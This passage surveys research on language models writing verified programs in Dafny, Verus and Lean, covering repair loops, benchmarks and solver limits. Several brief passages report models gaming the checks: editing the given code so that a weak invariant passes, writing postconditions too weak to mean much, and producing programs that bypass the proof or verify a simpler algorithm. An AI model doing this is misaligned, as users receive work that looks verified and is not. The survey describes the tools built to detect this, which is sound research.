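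Liu and colleagues trace three of SkillForge's 15 final failures to misdiagnosis. They report that the diagnosis step succeeds 88.2% of the time, but they count a diagnosis as successful if it gives a valid category and location, which is easier than being correct. They also describe the opposite mistake by a rival agent that chooses its own repairs. Its program for computing an absolute value lacked a postcondition that the result is not negative. The agent added unnecessary branches to the body, undid them and tried another implementation. It then added the postcondition with a typing error and ran out of rounds.

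*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) is more cautious about changing code. When a VC is unproved, the system revises only the specification side, which includes the contract. It may change the code only after several such attempts have failed and there is persistent evidence that the code's structure, such as a loop with many early exits, is blocking the proof. This protects working code from needless edits, but if the code is wrong, the system changes a specification that may have been right in the first few rounds.

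When the verifier reports several failures at once, the system must also choose which to repair first. *VeruSteer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Verus reports that the invariant may not be preserved and that the addition may overflow. The usual priority list puts overflow first, and the recorded run then spends its remaining four rounds on a single assertion without proving it. If the model repairs the invariant first, the program verifies in the fifth round. The invariant relates the running sum to its mathematical value, and together with a bound on that value, it helps rule out the overflow.

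No fixed priority would have worked throughout this example. Later on the successful path, Verus reported an unproved assertion together with a possible overflow three times. The model had to repair the assertion first twice and the overflow first once. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a selector on the outcomes of alternative repair orders. In a replay of 1,270 recorded cases, the selector raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194. There isn't much more to gain from ordering alone. Of 3,224 cases they collected, only 718 ever had a choice between kinds of error on the default path, and only 39 were verified under another order but not under the default one.

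### Discarding bad candidates with Houdini

A model often proposes good and bad invariants together, and one bad clause is enough for the verifier to reject the annotated program. Houdini, an algorithm older than today's language models, can separate them without another call to the model. Lahiri and Vanegue (2010), in *ExplainHoudini*, describe its input as a set of candidate annotations and its output as a consistent subset of them. For loop invariants it works as follows:

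1. Take all the candidates together as the invariant, and check entry and preservation for each one.
2. Discard every candidate that fails.
3. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none fails.
4. Check whether the survivors prove the postcondition.

Each repetition removes at least one candidate, so the number of verifier runs grows at most linearly with the number of candidates, even though the number of possible subsets grows exponentially.

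Take the loop from the previous section, which adds 1 to i and 2 to j while i < n and should finish with j = 2n. Suppose a model proposes four candidates:

| Candidate | Entry | Preservation, first run | Preservation, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| j = 2i | holds | holds | holds |
| i ≤ n | holds | holds | holds |
| j ≤ n | holds | fails | discarded |
| j is even | holds | holds | holds |

With n = 1, the starting values i = 0 and j = 0 satisfy all four candidates, but one pass through the loop changes j to 2, which is more than n. Houdini discards j ≤ n and runs the verifier again. The other three candidates pass and are enough to prove the postcondition. The previous section proved it with only j = 2i and i ≤ n, so the proof doesn't need the fact that j is even, but keeping it does no harm.

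A clause that would fail alone can pass when the verifier assumes the candidates together. In the previous section, j ≤ 2n was not inductive on its own. It is inductive alongside j = 2i, because the guard i < n then ensures that j + 2 is at most 2n. If Houdini discarded j = 2i, it would have to discard j ≤ 2n in the next run.

However, Houdini can't add candidates. If the model had left out i ≤ n, the remaining candidates would be j = 2i and "j is even", which are inductive but too weak to prove the postcondition, so somebody would still have to think of the bound. Lahiri and Vanegue argue that to improve the set of candidates, people need to know why Houdini removed one. A model asked for better candidates could use the same information.

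In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) combined Houdini with GPT-4, a model long since superseded, in a tool called Loopy. They requested 15 answers for each of 469 single-loop C programs. With a detailed prompt, at least one answer verified unchanged for 293 programs. For the others, Loopy pooled the clauses from all 15 answers and ran Houdini on the pool, which raised the total to 383. Often the answers included every clause the proof needed, but the clauses were spread over several answers.

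Loopy's repair loop added less. Kamath and colleagues kept the budget at 15 queries but used eight for first answers and up to seven for repairs, and the total rose to 398. The repair prompt listed which clauses had failed on loop entry and which had failed preservation, and gave different advice for each.

In one program, the model proposed y < 10 as a loop invariant, but y has no value until the first pass through the loop. The repaired clause was "x = 1 or y < 10", where x = 1 holds only before the first pass. Filtering made it possible to verify 90 programs, and repair added another 15. GPT-4 seems to have been better at proposing the parts of an invariant than at correcting one, though newer models may differ.

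For ten of the 71 programs that Loopy failed to verify, its invariant was correct and sufficient, but the verifier, Frama-C, couldn't complete the proof. In one case, the prover lacked rules for remainders. These are examples of the fourth reading, in which the repair loop gives the model a failure report for a correct invariant, and the model may well replace it with a worse one.

### Protecting the code and supplying proof steps

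*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) uses a similar filter. It removes clauses that are not inductive and retries the proof with the rest. If that fails, it restores the removed clauses, since one may be essential and only slightly wrong, and the model can still repair it in the next round.

DafnyPro also guards against changes to the code. Many tools ask the model for the whole annotated program, because separately generated annotations are hard to place when loops are nested. This lets the model change the code too. In one example, the original program sets b to a + 1 before a loop, but the model's version sets it to a. The proposed invariant, a ≤ b ≤ n, is false on entry to the original loop when a equals n, and the model's edit avoids this failure. DafnyPro parses each answer, strips out the annotations and rejects the answer if the remaining code differs from the original.

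The third part of DafnyPro is a list of eight proof strategies that don't depend on any particular program. A common one concerns arrays. A loop invariant usually describes the first i entries, written `a[..i]` in Dafny, while the postcondition describes the whole array, `a[..]`. After the loop, i equals the array's length and the two are the same, but Dafny may not make the connection. An assertion after the loop supplies it:

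```
assert a[..] == a[..a.Length];
```

The model sees these strategies together with all its failed attempts and picks out what seems relevant. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to ten attempts, DafnyPro verified 86% of DafnyBench, about 16 points more than a loop with verifier feedback alone. The strategies account for about ten points and the filter for about three. The rest came from fixing 70 benchmark programs that didn't compile because an earlier tool had removed their annotations carelessly. These fixes make the benchmark fairer, but the gain from them isn't evidence of how well the model repairs annotations.

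An array assertion like this clearly belongs after the loop, but often the model must work out both what to assert and where, possibly in several places. Silva, Mendes and Martins (2025), in *Inferring multiple helper Dafny assertions with LLMs*, first asked GPT-4.1 to insert all the assertions at once, but the model sometimes changed unrelated code. They then split the task in two. Their tool, DAISY, first chooses one or two lines where an assertion seems to be missing, then asks the model for ten candidates for each place. It inserts the candidates and runs the verifier on the result.

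DAISY chooses lines for new assertions both by asking the model and by applying a fixed rule to the error message, such as putting the new assertion just before the one that failed. In a small test that sorts the array 3, 5, 1 and then asserts the result, the missing assertion belongs before the call to the sorting method. The model chooses that position, but the rule puts the assertion after the call. Across 241 programs with one assertion removed, the model's choice of lines led to a proof for 51.5% and the rule's for 51.9%. They succeeded on partly different programs, so using both raised the rate to 63.4%. When the original positions were given, the rate was 66.4%, so having to find the positions lowered the combined method's rate by only 3 percentage points.

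The rate fell to 31.7% when more than one assertion was missing, and even that average includes easier programs that needed only one of them restored. Silva and colleagues removed pairs of assertions from 235 programs. In 63 of these, either assertion alone was enough for the proof, and DAISY repaired 56. In the other 172, the proof needed both assertions, and DAISY repaired 20. Giving it the original positions raised this only to 33, so the main difficulty was finding two assertions that worked together. DAISY makes a single attempt and doesn't return the new errors to the model. A loop that did might repair more of these programs, since the first correct assertion could change the errors the verifier reports.

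### Checking the model's argument step by step

A model may also fail to use an accurate error message because the mistake is in its reasoning, which the verifier doesn't check. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) have the model write down its reasoning so that a solver can check it. Their tool, LORIS, works on C programs with one loop.

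In their example, j counts from 1 to m, and each pass either adds 1 to a variable a or subtracts 1 from it. The program should end with a between −m and m. The model proposed the invariants −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0. These are true and inductive, but the exit VC fails because they give no upper bound on j. When told only that the invariants were insufficient, the model replaced the first one with the postcondition, −m ≤ a ≤ m, which the loop doesn't preserve. The students who copied the postcondition into `Flip_onto` did the same thing.

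LORIS handles the failed VC differently:

1. The model writes a numbered proof of the VC in ordinary language. One step says that j > m at the end of the loop, and therefore j = m + 1.
2. A separate session of the model translates each step into a logical implication, here (j > m) ⇒ (j = m + 1).
3. Z3 checks each implication and finds that this one is invalid, since j could be larger.
4. The model receives the faulty step, with the explanation that j > m does not imply j = m + 1, and revises its invariants.

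The model then added j ≤ m + 1 and kept the rest, and the proof succeeded. If LORIS finds an invalid step, it still assumes that step's conclusion when checking later steps, so an early mistake doesn't hide later ones.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on 460 programs, compared with about 85% for each of two earlier tools that return counterexamples to the model. These tools also differ from LORIS in how they assemble an invariant from the model's answers, so the checked arguments may not explain the whole gap. A more direct measure is how many programs LORIS solved even though the first attempt had failed in all five runs, which was 140 of the 445 it solved. Plain retries might have solved some of these, but probably not most. But a successful run took 56 seconds on average, against 12 for the faster of the two other tools, and used about four times as many tokens.

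The translation into logic can also go wrong. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and judged 83.3% of them correct. A bad translation may cause LORIS to flag a sound step as faulty or miss a faulty one, so the next attempt starts from a wrong diagnosis. The error can't cause a false proof, because Frama-C still has to verify the final invariants.

LORIS also has trouble when each step makes sense but the model's overall reading of the program is wrong. In one program, the proof depends on the fact that a branch that would make y negative can never run. The model's reasoning treated negative y as possible, and after the feedback it tried to improve its invariants for negative y instead of rechecking whether y could be negative.

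In another program, an invariant had to distinguish two cases by the value of a flag. The model had found both cases but hadn't specified which flag value each applied to, so the preservation VC failed. It then weakened the invariant until the loop preserved it, but the result was too weak to prove the final assertion.

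## How often models produce verified programs, and on which programs

Published success rates range from zero to 98%, and much of the spread comes from how much the model has to write. DafnyBench, on which King and Koutavas tested their small models, supplies the code and the contract, so the model only adds proof annotations. In *vericoding*, the model gets a contract and writes the code and the proof. In the most demanding tests, the model gets a description in English and writes the contract, the code and the proof. In other tests, the model gets finished code and must write a contract for it.

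Nobody should compare rates across these tasks directly. Even within one task a rate needs a date, because the models have improved so quickly.

### Annotating given code

In June 2024, Claude 3 Opus verified 68% of the programs in Loughridge's *DafnyBench*, the highest rate the paper reported. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) reran the test with the original prompts in September 2025 for *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, and Claude Opus 4.1 verified 89.2% of the 782 programs. Counting every program that at least one of their models verified raises the figure to 96.8%.

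AxDafny (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) got 92.7% of the programs to verify with Gemini 3.1 Pro. ICML lists the same work as *DafnyProver*. The system gives the model up to 20 rounds to refine its answer. In each round, the model receives its full previous attempt, the feedback on it, and a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. A separate call to the model rewrites the notebook after every round so that the prompt doesn't keep growing. With Gemini, 68.5% of the programs verified in a single attempt, and most of the later gains came within the first five rounds.

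Breen and colleagues report a lead of 6.5 percentage points over the best earlier result, which they take to be DafnyPro's 86.2%. Their lead over Claude Opus 4.1 is only 3.5 points. They also tried a looser version of the test, in which the model could add helper lemmas, which are separate facts it proves and then uses in the main proof. This raised GPT-5.5's score at the medium reasoning setting from 88.9% to 92.0%.

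Some models also reach high rates on real systems software, not only on short exercises. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) takes its proof tasks from systems that people had already verified in Verus. With the same simple agent, the best model proved 94% of the tasks and the older o4-mini only 17%. Among the 460 tasks whose original proofs use helper lemmas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate dropped from 92% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%.

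### Using tests to check the contract

The highest rate comes from one of the mixed cases. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (January 2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues removed every contract, invariant and helper assertion from 110 Dafny programs, leaving the code, a comment describing it in English, and test cases. In each round, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each wrote a full set of annotations, and the system kept the better set. After eight rounds, counting the first answer as one, 98.2% of the programs had passed, and they needed two rounds on average. Claude Opus 4.5 alone reached 96.4% in ten rounds.

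A model that writes its own contract could make the proof easy by writing a postcondition that guarantees very little. The test cases are meant to prevent this. Dafny tries to prove each test's assertion from the contract alone, as it does for any caller, rather than running the test. If the postcondition is too weak, the test fails to verify.

One of the programs searches an array for a value x and returns an index where x occurs, or −1 if there is none. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote two postconditions:

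- If the result is −1, x is not in the array.
- If the result is at least 0, it is a valid index and x is at that position.

The code satisfies both clauses of the contract. A test searches the array 3, 2, 1, 3 for the value 2 and asserts that the result is 1. The assertion fails to verify because the contract also allows a result of −5, to which neither clause applies. Adding a clause that the result is at least −1 fixes the contract.

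Ordinary tests can't catch the opposite mistake, a postcondition that is too strong. In another attempt, the model's postcondition also guaranteed the *first* position of x, which is true of this code but more than the comment requires. Every correct test still passes, because the stronger postcondition implies the weaker one. Faria and colleagues catch this with tests that should fail, such as asserting that a search for 3 in the same array returns 0. If Dafny proves that assertion, the postcondition is too strong.

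By the researchers' own comparison, the contracts for 106 of the 110 programs were logically equivalent to an expert's. Claude Opus 4.5 produced correct contracts for the other four once the researchers used the tests that should fail. The method depends on already having good tests. The programs are also short, averaging only about 23 lines of code.

### Why proof helpers predict failure

The two programs that defeated both models were fast modular exponentiation and prime factorization. Neither is long, but the expert proofs use four and ten lemmas. To see whether this was a pattern, Faria and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1,540 results, one for each program under each of 14 combinations of model, settings and prompting method. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of success:

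log-odds = c − 0.0735 L − 0.0475 A − 0.5825 H

L is the number of lines of code, A the number of annotation lines, and H the number of proof helpers, such as extra assertions and lemmas, all counted in the expert's solution. The constant c depends on the model and its settings. Each extra helper multiplies the odds of success by about 0.56, while each extra line of code multiplies them by 0.93. If a model has a 90% chance of success on one program, it has about a 47% chance on another with the same L and A but four more helpers. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the formula gives the success the higher chance about 91% of the time.

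Helpers are hard to write in advance because the need for them depends on what the prover can't prove on its own. For example, Dafny may need the assertion that 2 × 2 = 4 before a test that 4 is a perfect square. No reader of the program would think to write that down, and the model usually has no sign that it's needed until the proof fails. But experts also use more helpers when the argument is harder, as with prime factorization, so the regression can't separate the difficulty of predicting helpers from the difficulty of the argument.

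### Repair compared with fresh attempts

A success rate after eight rounds of repair doesn't show that the repair did anything. If a model has a 40% chance of verifying a program, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁸ = 98.3%.

A loop that discards every error message and starts again could look as impressive as one that uses the messages to repair the program, so a fair test of repair gives the same budget to fresh attempts.

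The formula has a catch, which is that a 40% average over a benchmark needn't mean a 40% chance on each program. The model might always solve two fifths of the programs and never solve the rest, and then eight attempts would still give 40%. Only an experiment can tell where a model lies between these extremes. Faria and colleagues ran one, and the table sets their results beside what the formula would predict from the first attempt:

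| Model | One attempt | Five fresh, by the formula | Five fresh, observed | Five with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together | 50.9% | 97.1% | 57.3% | 94.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4% | 95.6% | 51.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0% | 83.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 20.0% | 67.2% | 29.1% | 30.9% |

Fresh attempts mostly failed on the same programs. This would make sense if the attempts lacked a helper that only the verifier's output reveals, and over half of these programs need helpers. Repair greatly improved the recent models' results but barely changed GPT-4's.

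The comparison isn't perfectly fair. The repair prompt listed common fixes that the first prompt lacked, so some of the gain may come from that advice. Repair calls also cost more, about 7.9 cents against 4.6 for the pair of models. But four extra fresh attempts added only six points for the pair, and a few more seem unlikely to have added another 37.

Other comparisons are less favourable to repair. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that longer repair did no better for open models than more parallel attempts using the same amount of computing. Their main example, GPT-OSS-120B, stopped improving after a few rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving for 15 rounds and nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny, but that alone doesn't show whether repair did better than the same number of fresh attempts would have. Loopy's equal-budget test with GPT-4, described in the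 previous section, showed only a small gain from repair.

The pattern is similar for ordinary code. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave four models up to five attempts at short Python problems, using tests instead of a verifier. For the three stronger models, repair matched or beat five fresh samples and used fewer tokens. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did slightly better with fresh samples. Repair seems to be worth using once a model is good enough to use the error message, and the only way to find out whether it is good enough is to compare the two methods.

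### Writing the code as well as the proof

A model that writes the code as well as the proof has more to get wrong, but it can also choose code that is easy to prove. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 vericoding tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Lean, the author of a proof normally writes out its steps, and a small program checks them. At least one of nine models, each given at least five attempts, solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. Because these figures combine the successes of all nine models, the rates for single models are much lower.

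Zhao and colleagues suspected that easy tasks had inflated the success rates, and that the three languages had been tested on different problems. Their February 2026 benchmark has 77 textbook algorithms, such as balanced-tree operations and shortest paths in graphs, each with the same contract in every language.

| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
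| September 2025, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The drop between the two tests comes from harder problems, not worse models. Proving that a rotation in a red-black tree keeps the entries in order takes only local reasoning, while proving an insertion correct means showing that the whole tree stays balanced. The languages rank in the same order for Gemini, which suggests that Dafny is easier for models. In Verus, models often write code that doesn't parse, and in Lean they have to find the proof steps themselves and sometimes invoke lemmas that don't exist.

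The 2026 rates also exclude programs that verified but didn't implement the requested algorithm. For Gemini in Dafny, 55.8% of programs verified, but a second model, used as a judge, rejected over a quarter of those. Some of the rejected programs had bypassed the proof. Others had valid proofs of a simpler algorithm, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of which items belong together) without the step that makes it fast. The contract didn't mention speed, so the slower version still passed the verifier.

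Breen and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny contracts and had AxDafny write the code and the proofs. It verified 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones, which is 56.4% overall. They then compiled the verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran them on the competition's own tests:

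| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Too slow | Too much memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 verified programs gave a wrong answer, but 89 ran out of time or memory, so fewer than a third would have been accepted in the competition. This is partly because Dafny's sets and maps are slow once compiled to Python, and partly because the need for a proof favors the simplest algorithm. The test can't separate the two effects.

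Breen and colleagues compare their 56.4% with the 11.6% that GPT-5.5 verified in a single attempt. The comparison is uneven, as the previous subsection warned, because AxDafny had 20 attempts. By the independence formula, 20 fresh attempts at 11.6% would succeed 91.5% of the time. Real fresh attempts would surely fall far short of that, but nobody knows how far. The choice of model also matters a good deal. On the easy problems, GPT-5.5 verified 75% at its low reasoning setting and 86% at medium, while Claude Opus 4.5 verified 52%.

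### Programs with several contracts

When one function calls another, their contracts have to be compatible. If a function divides by a number it gets from another function, that other function's contract must guarantee that the number isn't zero. A model can write contracts that each look sensible and still omit such a guarantee, and the proof of the calling function then fails.

For *Local Success Does Not Compose* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues built a benchmark called DafnyCOMP. They joined two to five functions from programming exercises into chains, in which each function takes the previous one's output. They then removed the contracts and asked 13 models to restore them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 7% of the 300 programs with eight attempts at each, and GPT-4o succeeded on 0.3%. The final version of the paper (2026) reports a best rate of 2% on chains and adds 100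 programs with more complicated call structures, on which models also do badly.

These near-zero rates seem to be due in large part to having to produce every contract at once, so they don't prove that models can't handle interacting contracts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the verified programs that Xu and colleagues used to build the benchmark. It translated the chains from Python one piece at a time, with up to ten rounds of verifier feedback, and got 564 of 1,200 to verify. The same model restored the contracts for only 3.3% of the selected programs in eight attempts at the whole file. The tasks also differed in that the model could shape the code to suit the proof when translating. The final version of the paper reports that the difficulty persists with more computing effort per problem, so extra attempts alone are unlikely to remove it.

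Working in pieces also helps within a single operation. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, October 2025) describes Prometheus, which temporarily rewrites a program so that each method has at most one loop. The paper's example program finds the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list, using an outer loop over the starting points and an inner loop over the end points. In the original program, the inner loop's invariants must describe both that loop's progress and everything the outer loop has already covered. Prometheus moves the inner loop into its own method with its own contract, verifies the two methods separately, and then merges the code and proofs back into the original form.

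Rewriting the loops doesn't remove another difficulty in the same example. Its contract defines the sum of a list recursively as the first number plus the sum of the rest, while the loop adds numbers at the other end. The totals obviously agree, but Dafny can't verify this without a lemma proved by induction. Prometheus handles such difficulties by breaking a failed assertion or invariant into smaller lemmas and proving them one by one.

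With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Prometheus verified 19 of 22 array programs, while a plain feedback loop with the same time limit and number of runs verified 15. The four extra programs all had nested loops. In a second test, Wang and colleagues changed the contracts of 13 programs to fit the code less closely. Prometheus verified nine of these and the plain loop verified four. They then gave both systems eight harder programs with an outline of each proof in English. In five runs, Prometheus verified seven of the eight at least once and the plain loop verified two. Neither could verify the largest program, whose manual proof has 487 lines and 11 lemmas.

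Splitting a program further can make it harder to verify. When Wang and colleagues passed the inner method only the part of the list it needed, Prometheus verified five of eight programs instead of seven, because it then had to relate facts about that part to the whole list.

### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) extends the test to whole repositories. Each of its 43 tasks is a Lean project with several modules, adapted from real software in Python, Dafny, Verus or Coq (another proof language). The agent has to implement every operation and prove every specification. A specification often covers several operations together, for instance that a newly created bank account has a balance of zero. There are 2,705 specifications in total, about 63 per repository, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of its specifications within 90 minutes.

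GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27 of the 43 repositories, and 25 when Ye and colleagues supplied the code and asked only for proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 in the first version and 10 in the proof-only version, and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2 in each. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit would probably have narrowed the gap. Ten repositories were not solved by any model in either version.

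GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and finished 27 of the 43 repositories. It would have finished far fewer if its failures had been scattered at random. With an 87.3% chance of proving each specification independently, it would prove all of them in a repository with ten only about a quarter of the time, and in one with 63 almost never. The failures must therefore cluster, and nine of the 16 unfinished repositories had more than ten specifications left. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository typically depend on the same few missing invariants.

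They also used one set of GPT-5.5's finished proofs to count the layers of helper lemmas each specification needs. In the other runs, agents that wrote their own code proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 50.6% of those that needed four or more layers. This agrees with the regression on the 110 small programs, even though Lean and Dafny prove things in very different ways. Whether a specification involved more than one module made little difference by itself.

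Letting agents write their own code helped in some repositories and hurt in others. Across all four model configurations, 13 attempts succeeded only when the agent wrote its own code, and 17 only when it got the reference code. In five cases the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. In those cases, agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original algorithms. Agents settled on their code early, and when a proof got stuck they usually kept working on the proof instead of changing the code.

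### From English to a verified program

VerifyThis is an annual competition in which people get 90 minutes to specify, implement and verify an algorithm from a written description. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition's past challenges into 154 tasks and tested nine models on them with seven verification tools. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, passed 3.6% of the time on the first attempt and 9.4% after four rounds of feedback.

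The average combines very different pass rates for different tools. After feedback, o3-mini passed 25.3% of the tasks with CBMC but only 9.7% with Dafny. CBMC checks C programs by exploring runs up to a fixed length, so it needs no loop invariants. The pass rates may also overstate how often models succeed, since a model passes when the verifier accepts its code against a contract that it wrote itself. Deng and colleagues did ask each model whether its solution matched the description, but this is a weak check.

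The low rates came from 2025 models, so they don't establish a limit on what models can do from English. SkillForge's 91.6% with GPT-5.5 also started from English, but its tasks include ones as small as computing an absolute value, so the gap between the two results reflects both newer models and much easier problems. Running current models on the competition tasks would show how much each contributes.

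### Benchmarks the models may have seen

A model may do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. DafnyBench is especially prone to this because it consists largely of programs that Banerjee and colleagues describe as "scraped from the internet", and these often included the invariants that the model is supposed to restore. The rise from 68% to 92.7% could therefore reflect some memorization as well as better reasoning, and no published figure separates the two.

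Faria and colleagues checked for contamination in their 110 programs. They included ten new ones, and which group a program came from made no significant difference in a regression that controlled for size and helpers. With only ten new programs, that test could detect only a large effect. They also ran GPT-4, whose training data predates the public sources of the programs. After five fresh attempts, it was only 7.3 points behind GPT-5.2 without reasoning. They take the small gap as a sign of low contamination, but it is weak evidence because a newer model should do better anyway, by an unknown amount.

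Newer benchmarks try to avoid the problem from the start. Ye and colleagues wrote Vero's specifications in Lean themselves, and no public Lean proofs of them existed, so a model could not copy a finished proof. But the repositories that came from Dafny, Verus and Coq already had public proofs in those languages, and a model that had seen one could reuse its invariants. The competition problems behind AxDafny's benchmark are also public, though their Dafny contracts are new. Remembering an algorithm is only limited help in vericoding, because the model still has to find the invariants and lemmas.

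## When correct code and annotations still fail to verify

A repair loop can end without a proof even when the contract is right, the code is correct and the invariant is sufficient, because the prover can fail to prove a true verification condition (VC). Some of these failures are unavoidable, but most have practical, fixable causes.

### Why no prover can settle every VC

Suppose a program takes integers x, y and z and asserts that x³ + y³ + z³ ≠ 42. Its VC is true only if x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has no integer solution. In 2019, after mathematicians had searched for decades, Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with three 17-digit numbers. The VC is therefore false, but no ordinary prover would have shown that.

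In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has an integer solution. A VC can state that such an equation has no solution, so no prover can settle every VC. Even with unlimited time, some true VCs can't be proved from the prover's axioms. If every true VC of this kind had a proof, a computer could decide any equation by searching for a solution and for a proof that none exists at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed, which would contradict Matiyasevich's result.

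Simpler logics avoid the problem. Algorithms can decide any formula that only adds and compares integers and has no quantifiers (phrases such as "for all x"). The VCs of `Exchange` all have this form. Nelson and colleagues' strict push-button approach, with its bounded loops, also uses only formulas that a solver can decide.

Most verifiers accept contracts richer than their solver can always decide, and rely on heuristics to check them. Even multiplying two variables, which makes the arithmetic nonlinear, can cause trouble. *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of vWasm, a verified compiler for web programs, switched off the solver's nonlinear arithmetic because of its reputation for unreliable proofs.

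### Quantifiers and triggers

A solver can't try every value of x in a fact that begins "for all x", so it has to choose which *instances* (copies of the fact with a particular value filled in) to use. Verifiers guide the choice with a *trigger*, a pattern attached to the fact. When a term matching the pattern appears, the solver adds the corresponding instance.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, illustrate this with three statements that can't all be true:

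- For all x, f(x + 1) > f(x), with the trigger f(x).
- f(0) > 0.
- f(3) < 0.

The term f(0) matches the trigger, which gives f(1) > f(0). That instance contains the new term f(1), which matches again, and after three instances the solver has derived f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, a contradiction. Without the third statement there would be no contradiction, and the solver could go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever, which is called a *matching loop*. Solvers guard against matching loops by limiting the depth of such chains, but too low a limit blocks instances the proof needs, and the solver then returns "unknown". Too many instances cause a timeout instead.

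A low depth limit can make a proof succeed on some runs and fail on others, as happened with a lemma from IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The lemma states the values of several powers of two, including 2⁶⁴, using a function that defines each power as twice the one before. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues) reports that Dafny's limit let Z3 unfold this definition only about 32 times. The proof could still succeed if Z3 happened to work out the smaller powers first, because it could then reuse those steps for the larger ones. Doubling the limit made the proof reliable.

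Cebeci and colleagues also give a much smaller problem on which a trigger fails. One statement is "A(0) or B(0)", and the other is that A(x) and B(x) are both false for every x, with the trigger A(x). Setting x to 0 gives a contradiction. However, if Z3 first makes B(0) true, the "or" already holds, so Z3 treats A(0) as irrelevant, ignores it when matching triggers, and never creates the instance for x = 0. When the researchers made Z3 choose its branches at random, it returned "unknown" half the time.

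### A missing theorem about `Reverse`

Some true facts don't follow from any fixed number of instances, because they need induction. The correct invariant of `Flip_onto` depends on one. Its main clause is Reverse(S) o T = Reverse(#S) o #T. Suppose the library defines `Reverse` by taking entries off the back of a string:

- Reverse of the empty string is the empty string.
- Reverse(u o (x)) = (x) o Reverse(u).

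For the preservation VC, let S and T be the stacks before a pass, and let S = (x) o R. The pass leaves R in the first stack and (x) o T in the second, so the goal is Reverse(R) o (x) o T = Reverse(#S) o #T. The proof rewrites the left side until it matches the right:

| Expression | Why it equals the line above |
|---|---|
| Reverse(R) o ((x) o T) | left side of the goal |
| (Reverse(R) o (x)) o T | joining is associative |
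| (Reverse(R) o Reverse((x))) o T | a one-entry string is its own reverse |
| **Reverse((x) o R) o T** | **Reverse(u o v) = Reverse(v) o Reverse(u)** |
| Reverse(S) o T | S = (x) o R |
| Reverse(#S) o #T | the invariant before the pass |

The step in bold needs the theorem. It doesn't follow from the definition alone, because the definition works from the back of the string and x is at the front. The prover could handle the last entry of R separately, but it would then have to prove the same thing for a shorter string. R can have any length, so case-splitting never finishes.

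The theorem that Smith and colleagues print for a nearly identical loop is also for a new entry at the back of a string. Their verification condition (VC) has the new entry at the front, so it needs the mirror image of that theorem. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a prover that works by substitution can't use the printed theorem to prove the VC.

Somebody therefore has to prove the general theorem by induction on v. If v is empty, both sides are Reverse(u). Otherwise, v = w o (y), and the theorem already holds for w:

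Reverse(u o w o (y)) = (y) o Reverse(u o w) = (y) o Reverse(w) o Reverse(u) = Reverse(v) o Reverse(u)

Once this theorem is in the library, the prover sets u to (x) and v to R and proves the VC. In Dafny, the programmer or model would write the theorem as a lemma and call it inside the loop with those two values. The code and the invariant don't change.

A repair loop that treats the invariant as the error might weaken it instead, replacing the clause with |S| + |T| = |#S| + |#T|. Preservation is then easy to prove because `Reverse` no longer appears, but the exit VC fails because two stacks can have the right total length and the wrong contents. The postcondition uses `Reverse`, so a sufficient invariant has to relate `Reverse` to what the program's loop has done so far.

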